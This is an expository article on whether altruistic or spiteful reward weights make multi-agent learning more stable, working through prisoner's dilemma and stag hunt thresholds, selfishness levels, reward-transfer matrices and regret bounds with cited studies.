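# Do Altruism and Spite Make Multi-Agent Learning More Stable than Selfish Play?

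## What are social preferences, and what counts as a stable outcome of learning?

Multi-agent learning is the study of decision-makers who learn by trial and error at the same time, when the result of each one's actions depends on what the others do. Examples include drivers choosing a route to work and software agents trained to play games together. The textbook assumption is that each learner tries to raise only its own payoff. But people often give something up to help others, and sometimes to hurt them. Economists call these tendencies social preferences. Researchers have built them into artificial learners by changing the reward signal so that another agent's gain counts partly as the learner's own gain (altruism) or loss (spite).

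Whether altruism or spite makes learning more stable involves three questions: whether play settles down, whether the point where it settles survives a disturbance, and how well off the players are there. Answering one doesn't answer the others, as a very small game shows.

### One game, played selfishly

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

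| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are material payoffs, meaning what the players receive before we account for any concern they have for others. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Game theorists call such an action dominant. A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. The only one in this game is mutual defection. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but either could then gain 2 by switching to defection.

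A game with this conflict is called a social dilemma. Each player gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the group's total payoff must rise whenever a player switches to cooperating. The game in the table meets this condition, with totals of 2, 5 and 6 for zero, one and two cooperators.

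An equilibrium is a property of the payoffs alone, so explaining how players reach one requires a learning rule, a procedure by which a player changes its behaviour in response to past payoffs. Under best reply, a player switches to whatever action is best against the other's current one. Starting from mutual cooperation, first one player and then the other switches to defection, and neither switches again. A gradient learner cooperates with probability p and adjusts p slightly in the direction that raises its expected payoff. If the other player cooperates with probability q, that payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq, whose slope in p is −(1 + q). This is always negative, so p falls to zero. Under multiplicative weights, a player keeps a score for each action and multiplies it after each round by a factor that grows with what the action earned or would have earned. Defection always has the larger factor,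 so the player comes to defect almost all the time. All three rules lead to mutual defection. Different rules tend to agree in this way when each player has a dominant action, but in most games players don't have one.

In a potential game, a single function of the players' joint choices rises whenever a player improves its own payoff by switching alone. The definition in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) requires only that the function and the switching player's payoff always change in the same direction. If the number of possible joint choices is finite, the function cannot rise forever, so players who improve one at a time must eventually stop. Matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, has no such function because one player always wants to switch. The prisoner's dilemma does have one, which assigns 0 to mutual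 cooperation, 2 to either outcome with a single defector, and 3 to mutual defection. As this function rises from 0 to 2 to 3, the players' total payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2.

Theorists also judge learners by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best fixed action, given what the others did. When players have social preferences, regret can be measured in the payoffs they receive (material regret) or in the altruistic or spiteful objectives they are trying to increase (modified regret).

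### Putting a weight on the other player

The simplest social preference needs one number. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, gives each player the objective

modified payoff = own material payoff + r × (sum of the others' material payoffs).

The altruism weight r is positive for altruism, zero for selfishness and negative for spite. At r = 1 a player values everyone's payoff equally with its own, and Milchtaich takes this as the upper limit. Replacing every material payoff by the modified one yields a new game, the modified game, and a learner with social preferences is simply a learner playing that game. With r = 0.5, a row player who defects against a cooperator has 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while the exploited cooperator has 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The whole table becomes:

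| r = 0.5 | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The game is now Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is still slightly better against a cooperator (5 versus 4.5), but cooperating is now better against a defector (2.5 versus 1.5). Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation becomes one only at a larger r. In the two equilibria without randomization, one player cooperates and the other defects. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between its two actions.

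Spite of the same size works the other way:

| r = −0.5 | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1.5, 1.5 | −2.5, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, −2.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Defection was already dominant, and the gain from defecting rises from 2 to 3.5 against a cooperator and from 1 to 3 against a defector.

Interdependence theory, from psychology, calls the payoff table set by the rules of the game the "given matrix" and the table a player acts on the "effective matrix". *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) starts from this theory. Welfare is calculated from the given matrix, so two mild altruists who reach a lopsided outcome of the r = 0.5 game receive 5 and 0, no matter how much the second values the first's payoff.

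### Other formulas for the same idea, and for different ones

Psychologists usually express concern for others as an angle, which they call social value orientation. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, give the standard two-player form, here with payoffs in place of their costs:

cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff.

An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° weights both players equally, 90° counts only the other player's payoff, and negative angles are competitive. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) traces this geometry to work by Griesinger and Livingston in 1973. Dividing the expression by cos θ, which is positive for angles strictly between −90° and 90°, gives the player's own payoff plus tan θ times the other's. So r = tan θ, and the weights of 0.5 and −0.5 above correspond to angles of about 26.6° and −26.6°.

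That rule works for angles in a formula, but it can give the wrong r for angles measured by a questionnaire. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, score people on six choices about dividing money. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) write the score as the arctangent of (average amount given to the other person − 50) / (average amount kept − 50). The six choices do not cover the whole circle evenly, so a perfect altruist, whose r is infinite, scores only 61.39°. A perfectly consistent competitor, who maximises their own payoff minus the other person's, has r = −1 but scores −16.26°, whose tangent is about −0.29.

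Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, has at least three versions of the angle. McKee and colleagues treated it as a target. Their agent converts the ratio of the others' average reward to its own into an angle, and is penalized in proportion to the distance between that angle and its target. No fixed r describes such an agent, because the weight it places on others' rewards depends on the current rewards. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) returned to the linear cosine-and-sine form. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds the cosine-and-sine term, with strength k, to the agent's own reward. Ignoring the running averages the paper uses to measure outcomes, the relative weight on the other player is then k sin θ / (1 + k cos θ). At 45° and k = 1, this weight is 0.41, whereas the tangent rule would give 1.

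Inequity aversion is a different idea. People who have it care about gaps between payoffs, and Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), gave it the formula that nearly everyone has used since. For two players it is

own payoff − a × (amount by which one is behind) − b × (amount by which one is ahead),

where only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. With more players, each penalty is an average over the others. Fehr and Schmidt, who write the parameters as alpha and beta, assume that b is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than a, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They put no ceiling on a. A player with a = 4 would give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars from someone richer.

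Rearranging the formula relates it to r. When the player is behind, its objective is (1 + a) × own − a × other's, which is spite with r = −a/(1 + a). When it is ahead, the objective is (1 − b) × own + b × other's, which is altruism with r = b/(1 − b). An inequity-averse player is thus spiteful towards the richer and altruistic towards the poorer. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) brought the formula into reinforcement learning and describes the two halves as simple models of envy and guilt. Each agent's rewards had to be smoothed over time first, since two agents seldom earn at the same instant. The strongest results came at a = 5 and b = 0.05, which means strong envy and weak guilt.

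The remaining forms are all linear, and nearly all reduce to r. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) writes the general case as one weight on the agent's own reward plus another on the other's, so r is the second weight divided by the first. Willis and colleagues let each player keep a share s of its payoff and divide the rest equally among the others, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies the same share to games with many steps. Work on congestion games, where players choose routes or machines that slow down as more players use them, uses costs instead of payoffs. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues have each player minimise (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the total cost. The total includes the player's own cost, so the weight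 on that cost is 1 and α equals r. Apt and Schäfer add α times the total payoff to the player's full own payoff, so their α differs from r.

| Form | Objective | r | Setting that matches r = 0.5 with two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation angle θ | cos θ × own + sin θ × average of others | tan θ / (n − 1); for two players, tan θ | θ ≈ 26.6° |
| Own-payoff share s | s × own + (1 − s) × average of others | (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s); for two players, (1 − s)/s | s = 2/3 |
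| Congestion-game weight α | (1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost | α | α = 0.5 |
| Weight α on top of own payoff | own + α × total | α / (1 + α) | α = 1 |
| Split weight ξ | (1 − ξ) × own + ξ × sum of others | ξ / (1 − ξ) | ξ = 1/3 |

In the table, n is the number of players, and it changes the r that a given angle corresponds to. An angle of 45° means r = 1 in a two-player game, but r = 0.25 towards each of the other four players in a five-player game.

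Even after conversion, two forms with the same r can lead to different learning speeds, because multiplying a player's whole objective by a positive number changes the size of a gradient learner's steps without changing the equilibria. The forms also differ in what players receive. The share s describes a contract that transfers rewards between players, so Willis and colleagues' players receive the redistributed amounts, whereas an altruist in the modified game receives its original material payoff. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that doesn't fit in the table. It starts with the congestion-game form and takes the logarithm of every payoff, so the weight applies to proportional gains and losses, and a loss of a given size counts for more when the player has less.

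### Five things "stable" can mean

In the weakest sense, an outcome is stable if no single player can gain by changing strategy once while everyone else keeps theirs. Chen and colleagues note that economists and computer scientists have traditionally identified "stable outcomes" with Nash equilibria, which are stable in this sense, and much of the work on congestion games follows that usage.

Static stability asks about incentives a short distance away. Milchtaich's test imagines the players moving one after another from the equilibrium strategy y to some nearby alternative x, and requires that the moves lower the mover's payoff on average. For two players, with g(x, y) for the payoff of using x against y, the condition is

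½ [g(x, x) − g(y, x) + g(x, y) − g(y, y)] < 0

for every x close to y. Take the random equilibrium of the r = 0.5 game, where both cooperate with probability 2/3. The left side works out at −0.75 × (x − 2/3)², which is negative for every other x. The equilibrium passes.

Dynamic stability, unlike that static test, depends on how players respond to their incentives. An equilibrium is dynamically stable if, under a given learning rule, play returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose two gradient learners are at the equilibrium that just passed the static test, where each cooperates with probability two-thirds, and a disturbance moves one to 0.70 and the other to 0.65. Each learner's slope is 1 − 1.5 times the other's probability of cooperating, so the more cooperative player faces a slope of +0.025 and the less cooperative one a slope of −0.05. They move further apart until one always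 cooperates and the other always defects. Milchtaich's static test does not detect this instability because it has both players shift to the same alternative, while these two move in opposite directions. No equilibrium in random choices of a two-player matrix game passes his stricter test for players in separate roles. Yet with the same payoffs, the two-thirds mixture does recover from small shocks in a single large population where successful actions spread by imitation, so its stability depends on the learning process.

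Even under one learning rule, details such as the learning rate can change the outcome. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies gradient learners that play a dilemma repeatedly and react to their partner's last move. In one population, all agents learned at the same rate, and by step 1,900 they had reached a region from which permanent defection was certain to follow. In another, learning rates varied between agents, and the population moved towards tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

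Experimenters who train neural networks can rarely compute an equilibrium, let alone test one, so they often call a result stable if it comes out similar each time they repeat the training. A game can fail this test even when every run settles. In the r = 0.5 game, the two gradient learners always settle, but tiny differences at the start decide which one becomes the cooperator. McKee and colleagues report this kind of variation between runs in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Their four selfish populations earned a mean collective return of −9.9 (standard deviation 11.7), while the four altruistic ones averaged 563.8 (standard deviation 235.2). Four runs are few, but on this measure the selfish populations had much more repeatable results, though they consistently failed to keep the river clean.

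The fifth meaning concerns the preferences themselves. A population is stable in this sense if newcomers with other preferences cannot do better than the residents and spread. Suppose everyone has r = 1. Cooperation is then dominant in the modified game, and every run of every learning rule above ends in cooperation. But a single selfish newcomer collects 5 in each encounter, while the residents collect 3 from one another. If material success decides who multiplies, selfish preferences will spread. Milchtaich says his results concern the stability of the equilibrium, not of altruism, and he takes r as given. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable when a few players using a different strategy cannot spread, but this definition compares strategies within one game, with everyone's preferences held fixed. In symmetric two-player matrix games, it is equivalent to Milchtaich's static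 stability.

An outcome can be stable in all five senses and still be bad, as mutual defection between selfish players is. It is the only equilibrium. A player who drifts towards cooperation earns less, so mutual defection is statically stable, and best reply, gradient steps and multiplicative weights all return to it. Repeated runs end there. No newcomer, whatever its disposition, can earn more than 1 against a defector, so none can invade. Yet mutual defection has the lowest total payoff in the table, 2 out of a possible 6. Two standard ratios measure this kind of loss. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best achievable total, and the price of stability compares the best equilibrium with that total. For costs, the ratio is the equilibrium's total divided by the lowest possible total; for payoffs, it is the highest possible total divided by the equilibrium's. Because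 there is only one equilibrium here, both ratios equal 3. Despite its name, the price of stability measures how good an equilibrium is, not whether play would return to it.

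## How much concern for others makes cooperation a stable outcome?

Selfish players of the prisoner's dilemma settle on mutual defection, and small disturbances don't move them away from it. A large enough altruism weight r does move them away, but the change happens in stages as r increases. For games with two actions, simple algebra gives the exact values of r at which outcomes gain or lose stability.

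### Two thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players in the dilemma above have the same r. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3r and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when r is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5r and defecting is worth 1 + r, so cooperating is better when r is above 1/4.

| Altruism weight | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibria without randomization | Material payoffs |
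|---|---|---|---|---|
| r below 1/4 | Defect | Defect | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| r between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | 0, 5 or 5, 0 |
| r above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate | 3, 3 |

Altruism doesn't change the final outcome when r is below 1/4. A player with r = 0.2 defects just as a selfish player does, and spite only increases the advantage of defecting.

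Between the thresholds, each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's action, a pattern called anti-coordination. Moderate altruism therefore replaces one equal outcome, mutual defection, with two unequal ones in which one player cooperates and the other defects. The total payoff rises from 2 to 5, but the defector gets all 5, while the cooperator drops from 1 to 0. The cooperator still has no reason to switch, because cooperating is its best reply to a defector.

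In the random equilibrium in this range, each player cooperates with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r), which rises from 0 at r = 1/4 to 1 at r = 2/3. At r = 0.5 this is the two-thirds mixture from before, which gives each player an average payoff of 2.56. The random equilibrium is stable in a large population of imitators, so cooperation there rises smoothly with r. It is not stable between two gradient learners, so the number of cooperators in a pair jumps from zero to one and then to two as r increases.

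Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, gives the thresholds for any prisoner's dilemma. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The threshold is (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector. The threshold against a cooperator is the larger of the two when greed, T − R, exceeds fear, P − S. In the dilemma above, greed is 2 and fear is 1.

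Changing the payoffs to T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0 makes greed 1 and fear 2, which swaps the two thresholds. Cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator once r exceeds 1/4, but the better reply to a defector only once r exceeds 2/3. Between those values, each player does best by matching the other, so altruism makes mutual cooperation stable but mutual defection remains stable too. At r = 0.5, cooperating is better if the other player cooperates with probability above 1/3.

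Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, call players whose r lies between the thresholds "conditional defectors" when greed is larger than fear and "conditional cooperators" when fear is larger than greed. Conditional defectors cooperate with selfish players and defect on altruists, while conditional cooperators treat others as others treat them.

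Beliefs matter for the same reason. In the original dilemma, a player who expects the other to cooperate with probability q cooperates only if r is above (1 + q)/(4 − q). The required r is 1/4 if the player expects certain defection, about 0.43 at even odds and 2/3 if it expects certain cooperation. Trust makes cooperation harder to sustain here because defecting gains a player more when the other cooperates. When fear is larger than greed, the required r falls as trust grows, and expectations can be self-fulfilling. Hashidate shows that if players know only their own altruism, the same game can then have both a fully cooperative and a fully uncooperative equilibrium, even when everybody is right about how altruism is distributed.

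The thresholds also depend on how a formula measures gains. The altruists in Xu and colleagues care about the logarithms of payoffs, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a weight of (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). Logarithms require payoffs above zero, so a constant must be added to those of the original dilemma. Adding 1 gives payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 0.29, while the linear threshold stays at 2/3. Logarithms also change the type of game. A drop from 2 to 1 halves a player's payoff, so fear now outweighs greed, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium until the weight reaches 0.63. At a weight of 0.5, linear altruists reach an equilibrium where one cooperates and the other exploits, while logarithmic altruists can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

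### Stag hunts, where cooperation is already an equilibrium

In a stag hunt, even selfish players can sustain cooperation, and the difficulty lies in reaching it. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hare pays 3 whatever the other does. Stag pays 4 to each if both hunt it, and 0 to anyone who hunts it alone. With an altruism weight of r, the choices are worth:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
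|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 + 4r | 3r |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 + 3r |

Hunting stag yields 1 + 4r more than hunting hare if the other player hunts stag, and 3 less if the other player hunts hare. Stag is therefore the better reply when the probability q that the other player hunts stag is above 3/(4 + 4r).

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use this kind of threshold to work out which equilibrium learners will reach. In a simple model of learning, each player chooses the best reply to its current belief about what the other will do, then adjusts that belief towards the other's latest action. If both beliefs start above the threshold, both players hunt stag, both beliefs rise, and play stays there. If both start below it, both players end up hunting hare. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends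 on the details of the learning rule. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. The last two columns below give the share of all pairs of starting beliefs that certainly lead to each outcome.

| r | Belief needed to hunt stag | Certain to reach stag | Certain to reach hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 6% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
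| 1 | 0.375 | 39% | 14% |

Altruism thus makes the better outcome both easier to reach and more resistant to disturbance. A selfish player stops hunting stag if its partner fails to show up more than 25% of the time, while a player with r = 1 tolerates 62.5%. Spite has the opposite effect. At r = −0.25, a player's dislike of the other's gain of 4 exactly cancels the 1 it gains by joining the stag hunt, and the stag outcome loses its basin of attraction. With any more spite, hare is dominant and play settles there from every starting point, so the result is worse but more predictable.

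Hunting hare remains an equilibrium however altruistic the players are. A player who switches to stag while the other hunts hare loses 3 without benefiting the other player, so no amount of altruism makes the switch worthwhile.

This conflicts with part of Peysakhovich and Lerer's main theorem, which covers stag hunts in general. The theorem is correct that the basin of the better equilibrium grows as either player becomes more altruistic. It also states that a single altruist guarantees the better equilibrium past some level of altruism short of complete selflessness. That level is r = (d − c)/(b − d), where c is the payoff for hunting stag alone, b is the payoff for hunting hare when the other player hunts stag, and d is the payoff when both hunt hare. The guarantee holds only if b is larger than d, meaning that a hare hunter benefits when the other player hunts stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer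 also allow b = d, but their proof fails in that case. Their introductory example has b = d, because the safe action always gives a payoff of 1.

### Can one altruist help both players?

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested their prediction on that example. Hunting together gave each player a payoff of 2, and hunting alone gave a payoff of −g. The learners used policy gradients, a form of gradient learning that estimates the slope from sampled play, and made a random move 5% of the time. Each of 100 pairs trained for 2,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 100 rounds. Players chose the safe action more often when g was larger, and hunted more often when both were altruistic.

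Peysakhovich and Lerer then kept one learner selfish and varied only the other's altruism. Pairs with one altruist learned to hunt together more often than pairs with none. An altruist keeps hunting despite doubts that would make a selfish player stop, which gives a selfish partner time to discover that hunting is rewarding.

The same pattern appeared in three games on a five-by-five grid, where agents used deep neural networks to choose moves from an image of the board:

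- In Markov Stag Hunt, plants were worth 1 point to whoever collected them. A stag was worth 5 to each agent if they caught it together, and cost an agent g if it met the stag alone.
- In Harvest, a young plant was worth 1 to the agent that picked it, and a mature plant was worth 2 to both agents, so waiting paid off only if the other agent waited too.
- In Escalation, the agents earned a point each for every marked square they stepped on together. An agent that broke the streak cost its partner a penalty proportional to the streak's length.

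In a conference abstract of the same title, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) added a version of the video game Pong in which both agents scored for every hit and dropping the ball penalized the other agent. Altruism helped least in Markov Stag Hunt. In all three grid games, though, making only one agent altruistic raised that agent's own material payoff. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about its material payoff might therefore choose to make it altruistic.

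This advice has two conditions. The partner has to be able to learn, because an altruist loses if it waits for a partner that always hunts hare. Also, r shouldn't exceed 1, because above that level an agent may hurt itself more than it helps its partner in parts of a game that don't resemble a stag hunt.

Later work has made the stag outcome more likely without changing the agents' objectives. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares ordinary policy gradients with LOLA, a method in which a learner accounts for how its own behaviour will change what its opponent learns. From most starting points, ordinary learners ended at hare and LOLA learners at stag. In a simulated population of 200,000 LOLA learners, all adopted stag. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that 27.0% of 441 starting points on a grid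 led to stag under ordinary policy gradients, compared with 42.6% under a method that anticipates the partner's learning.

But anticipation can backfire in other games. In Hawk–Dove, which has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma with r between 1/4 and 2/3, a LOLA agent learning against itself chose the aggressive action 70% of the time. This gave a lower payoff than ordinary learners reached, and it wasn't an equilibrium.

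Players who settle on stag are also exposed to each other's mistakes. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied its learners' risk aversion in a multi-step stag hunt. The least risk-averse pairs settled on stag, with team returns near 60, and the most risk-averse settled on hare, with returns near 20. Adding noise to one partner's behaviour sharply reduced returns for agents that had learned stag, but returns held up for those that had learned hare. Altruism makes a player more willing to tolerate such noise, but it doesn't reduce the material loss. In the hunt above, a player with r = 1 whose partner hunts stag half the time still prefers stag, although it receives 2 on average and hare would give it 3.

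### Measuring how much concern a game requires

Apt and Schäfer turned the threshold calculation into a number that applies to any game. Each player adds α times the total payoff to its own, and the selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium without randomization. To find it, start at the best outcome and look at each player who would gain by leaving. Divide that player's gain by the resulting fall in the total. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of the move, and the largest appeal factor is the selfishness level. (If several outcomes tie for the highest total, only those from which no player would gain by moving to another tied outcome count, and the one with the lowest result sets the level.)

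In the original prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 2, while the total payoff falls by 1, from 6 to 5. The selfishness level α is therefore 2, which gives r = α/(1 + α) = 2/3.

The selfishness level measures the temptation to leave the best outcome, and it doesn't depend on how bad the equilibrium is. If each player got 2 instead of 1 from mutual defection, the price of anarchy would fall from 3 to 1.5, but the selfishness level would still be 2. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any price of stability above 1, there is a game that has both, so the two are unrelated in general.

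The concern for others needed for cooperation can rise or fall with group size, depending on the game. In one prisoner's dilemma for n players, cooperating costs c and gives b to every other player. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which converts to r = c/(b(n − 1)). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, two players need r = 1/3, but eleven players need only 1/30, because each cooperator helps ten others. In a public goods game, players contribute to a fund that is multiplied by m and split equally. The selfishness level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), or r = (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). If the fund doubles contributions, four players need r = 1/3 and ten need 0.44, because each contributor gets back less of its own contribution in a larger group. The required r approaches 1/2 as the group grows.

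Some games, such as Cournot competition, have an infinite selfishness level, which corresponds to r = 1. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. At the output that maximizes joint profit, a tiny increase by one firm barely lowers joint profit but still raises that firm's own profit, so the appeal factor has no upper limit. Unless firms have full concern for one another, they still have some incentive to overproduce.

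Learners can miss the best outcome even in a game with a selfishness level of 0. The stag hunt above has a level of 0 because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium, yet selfish learners end up hunting hare from most starting points.

Willis and colleagues therefore apply a stricter test, that cooperation be dominant for every player. Their symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own payoff that each player can keep while passing this test, with the rest divided equally among the others. For the original dilemma, s* is 0.6, which again corresponds to r = 2/3. In the version where fear exceeds greed, however, the selfishness level corresponds to r = 1/4 and the self-interest level to r = 2/3. Between those values, players can still get stuck at mutual defection.

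In Willis and colleagues' two-player dilemma, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Greed and fear are equal, so the middle range disappears, and cooperation becomes dominant at s* = 3/4, or r = 1/3. In their stag hunt, unlike the one above, two hare hunters get only 1 each, although a hare hunter still gets 3 when the other player hunts stag. Cooperation becomes dominant there at s* = 2/3, or r = 1/2. If hare always pays 3, no s* exists. That version also falls outside their definition of a social dilemma, because a player who switches from hare to stag alone lowers the total from 6 to 3.

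### Who should care about whom?

Splitting concern equally can waste some of it on players who don't affect one's own payoff. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with two three-player dilemmas where a defector gains 1. In the symmetrical game, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. In the cyclical game, a cooperator gives 3 to the next player in a ring and nothing to the third. Both games have s* = 3/5.

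To allow for unequal splits, Willis and colleagues use a reward-transfer matrix. Each row lists the shares of one player's payoff that go to each player, including the share it keeps, and each row adds up to 1. The general self-interest level, g*, is the largest share that every player can keep under any such matrix that makes cooperation dominant. In the cyclical game, the best matrix is:

| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
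|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Player 2's payoff | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player 3's payoff | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Player 1's cooperation gives player 2 a payoff of 3, and player 1 receives a quarter of that, or 0.75. Defecting would gain player 1 a payoff of 1, of which it would also keep 0.75. Each player shares its payoff only with the player whose cooperation it depends on, so g* is 3/4, the same as in the two-player game. In the symmetrical game, everyone depends on everyone, and g* stays at 3/5.

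In terms of r, the dilemma is no harder with three players than with two. Although s* drops from 3/4 to 3/5, s = 3/5 with three players still means r = 1/3 towards each of the others. In the symmetrical and cyclical games, s* keeps falling as players join because each player has more people to share with, but the required r doesn't change.

Willis and colleagues find the best matrix with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The program checks that no player gains from defecting under any combination of the others' choices. The number of combinations doubles with each added player, and in one test the computing time roughly tripled with each added player. The computation for seventeen players took about 86 seconds.

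Unequal transfers can also solve a coordination problem that no uniform r can. In a game Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison, three players do best when exactly two cooperate. Equal sharing at s = 3/5 makes all three such outcomes equilibria but does not determine who should defect. If the players first agree on who defects, unequal transfers can make that outcome dominant, although at least one player can then keep no more than 3/11 of its payoff.

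### Estimating the threshold by training

Algebra cannot be used to calculate s* in games with thousands of steps, because nobody can list the possible strategies. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, the 2025 follow-up by Willis and colleagues, estimates s* by training agents instead.

The method starts with one selfish agent and adds others until the game is full, so that the agents know the environment and have had ample opportunity to learn selfish behaviour. It then lowers s in steps and continues training at each one. Each agent at first weights its own reward 20 times as heavily as each other agent's (r = 0.05), and by the end it weights them equally (r = 1). The estimate of s* is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not significantly lower than the best total at any s. The test is demanding because the agents start out selfish. If they still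 move to cooperation at some s, cooperation is probably the only behaviour that learning can settle on at that s.

The three environments come from Melting Pot, a collection of test games for multi-agent learning. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when fewer remain in a patch, and an empty patch never recovers. Clean Up is a version of the river-cleaning game that McKee and colleagues used. In Externality Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward the agent that eats them and others reward the rest of the group.

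| Environment | Agents | Estimated s* | Corresponding r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | – |

Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total in the mushroom game, even though the rules made it look like a dilemma. When the experimenters mixed cooperative and selfish agents, the total was highest with one selfish agent among the five. Eating the mushrooms that help the group makes more of them grow, so a selfish agent that looks far enough ahead already has reason to eat them.

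The ranges are rough because they rest on five training runs per environment and a few values of s. The Commons Harvest result is fairly clear-cut, as the average total rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. The Clean Up estimate depends on the statistical cut-off. The experimenters rejected s = 0.29 because its p-value of 0.06 was below their cut-off of 0.1, but they would have accepted it under the more common cut-off of 0.05. The outcome at the threshold was also not always the best possible. In Commons Harvest, the seven sharing agents together collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone in the orchard.

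The estimates also depend on where training starts. A second set of runs began with agents that had only played alone, so they had not settled into selfish play with others. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated s*, though they took longer. It thus seems to take more concern for others to get agents out of an established selfish outcome than to keep new agents from falling into one.

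## Do social preferences lower regret?

The definition of regret given earlier becomes a formula if u is the player's payoff and T the number of rounds:

regret = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ [u(a, others' moves in round t) − u(actual moves in round t)],

where the sum runs from round 1 to round T. Researchers call this external regret. Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, define a no-regret algorithm as one whose regret grows more slowly than T against every possible sequence of moves by the others. Its average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

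### A guarantee that holds for any payoffs

Multiplicative weights, one of the three learning rules introduced at the start, is a no-regret algorithm. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) gives an upper bound of √((T/2) ln N) on its expected regret over T rounds, with N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. For two actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 18.6 in total, or about 0.02 per round.

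The regret bound does not depend on where the payoffs come from. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, note that simple algorithms drive average regret to zero on any sequence of payoffs, if the payoffs are bounded and the number of actions is finite. The learner doesn't need to know the payoff bound in advance. It can start with a guess, then double the guess and restart whenever a payoff exceeds it.

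A payoff modified by altruism or spite is still bounded, so selfish, altruistic and spiteful learners can all run the same algorithm. Each learner's average regret, measured against its own objective, then approaches zero. Social preferences therefore cannot explain why regret vanishes.

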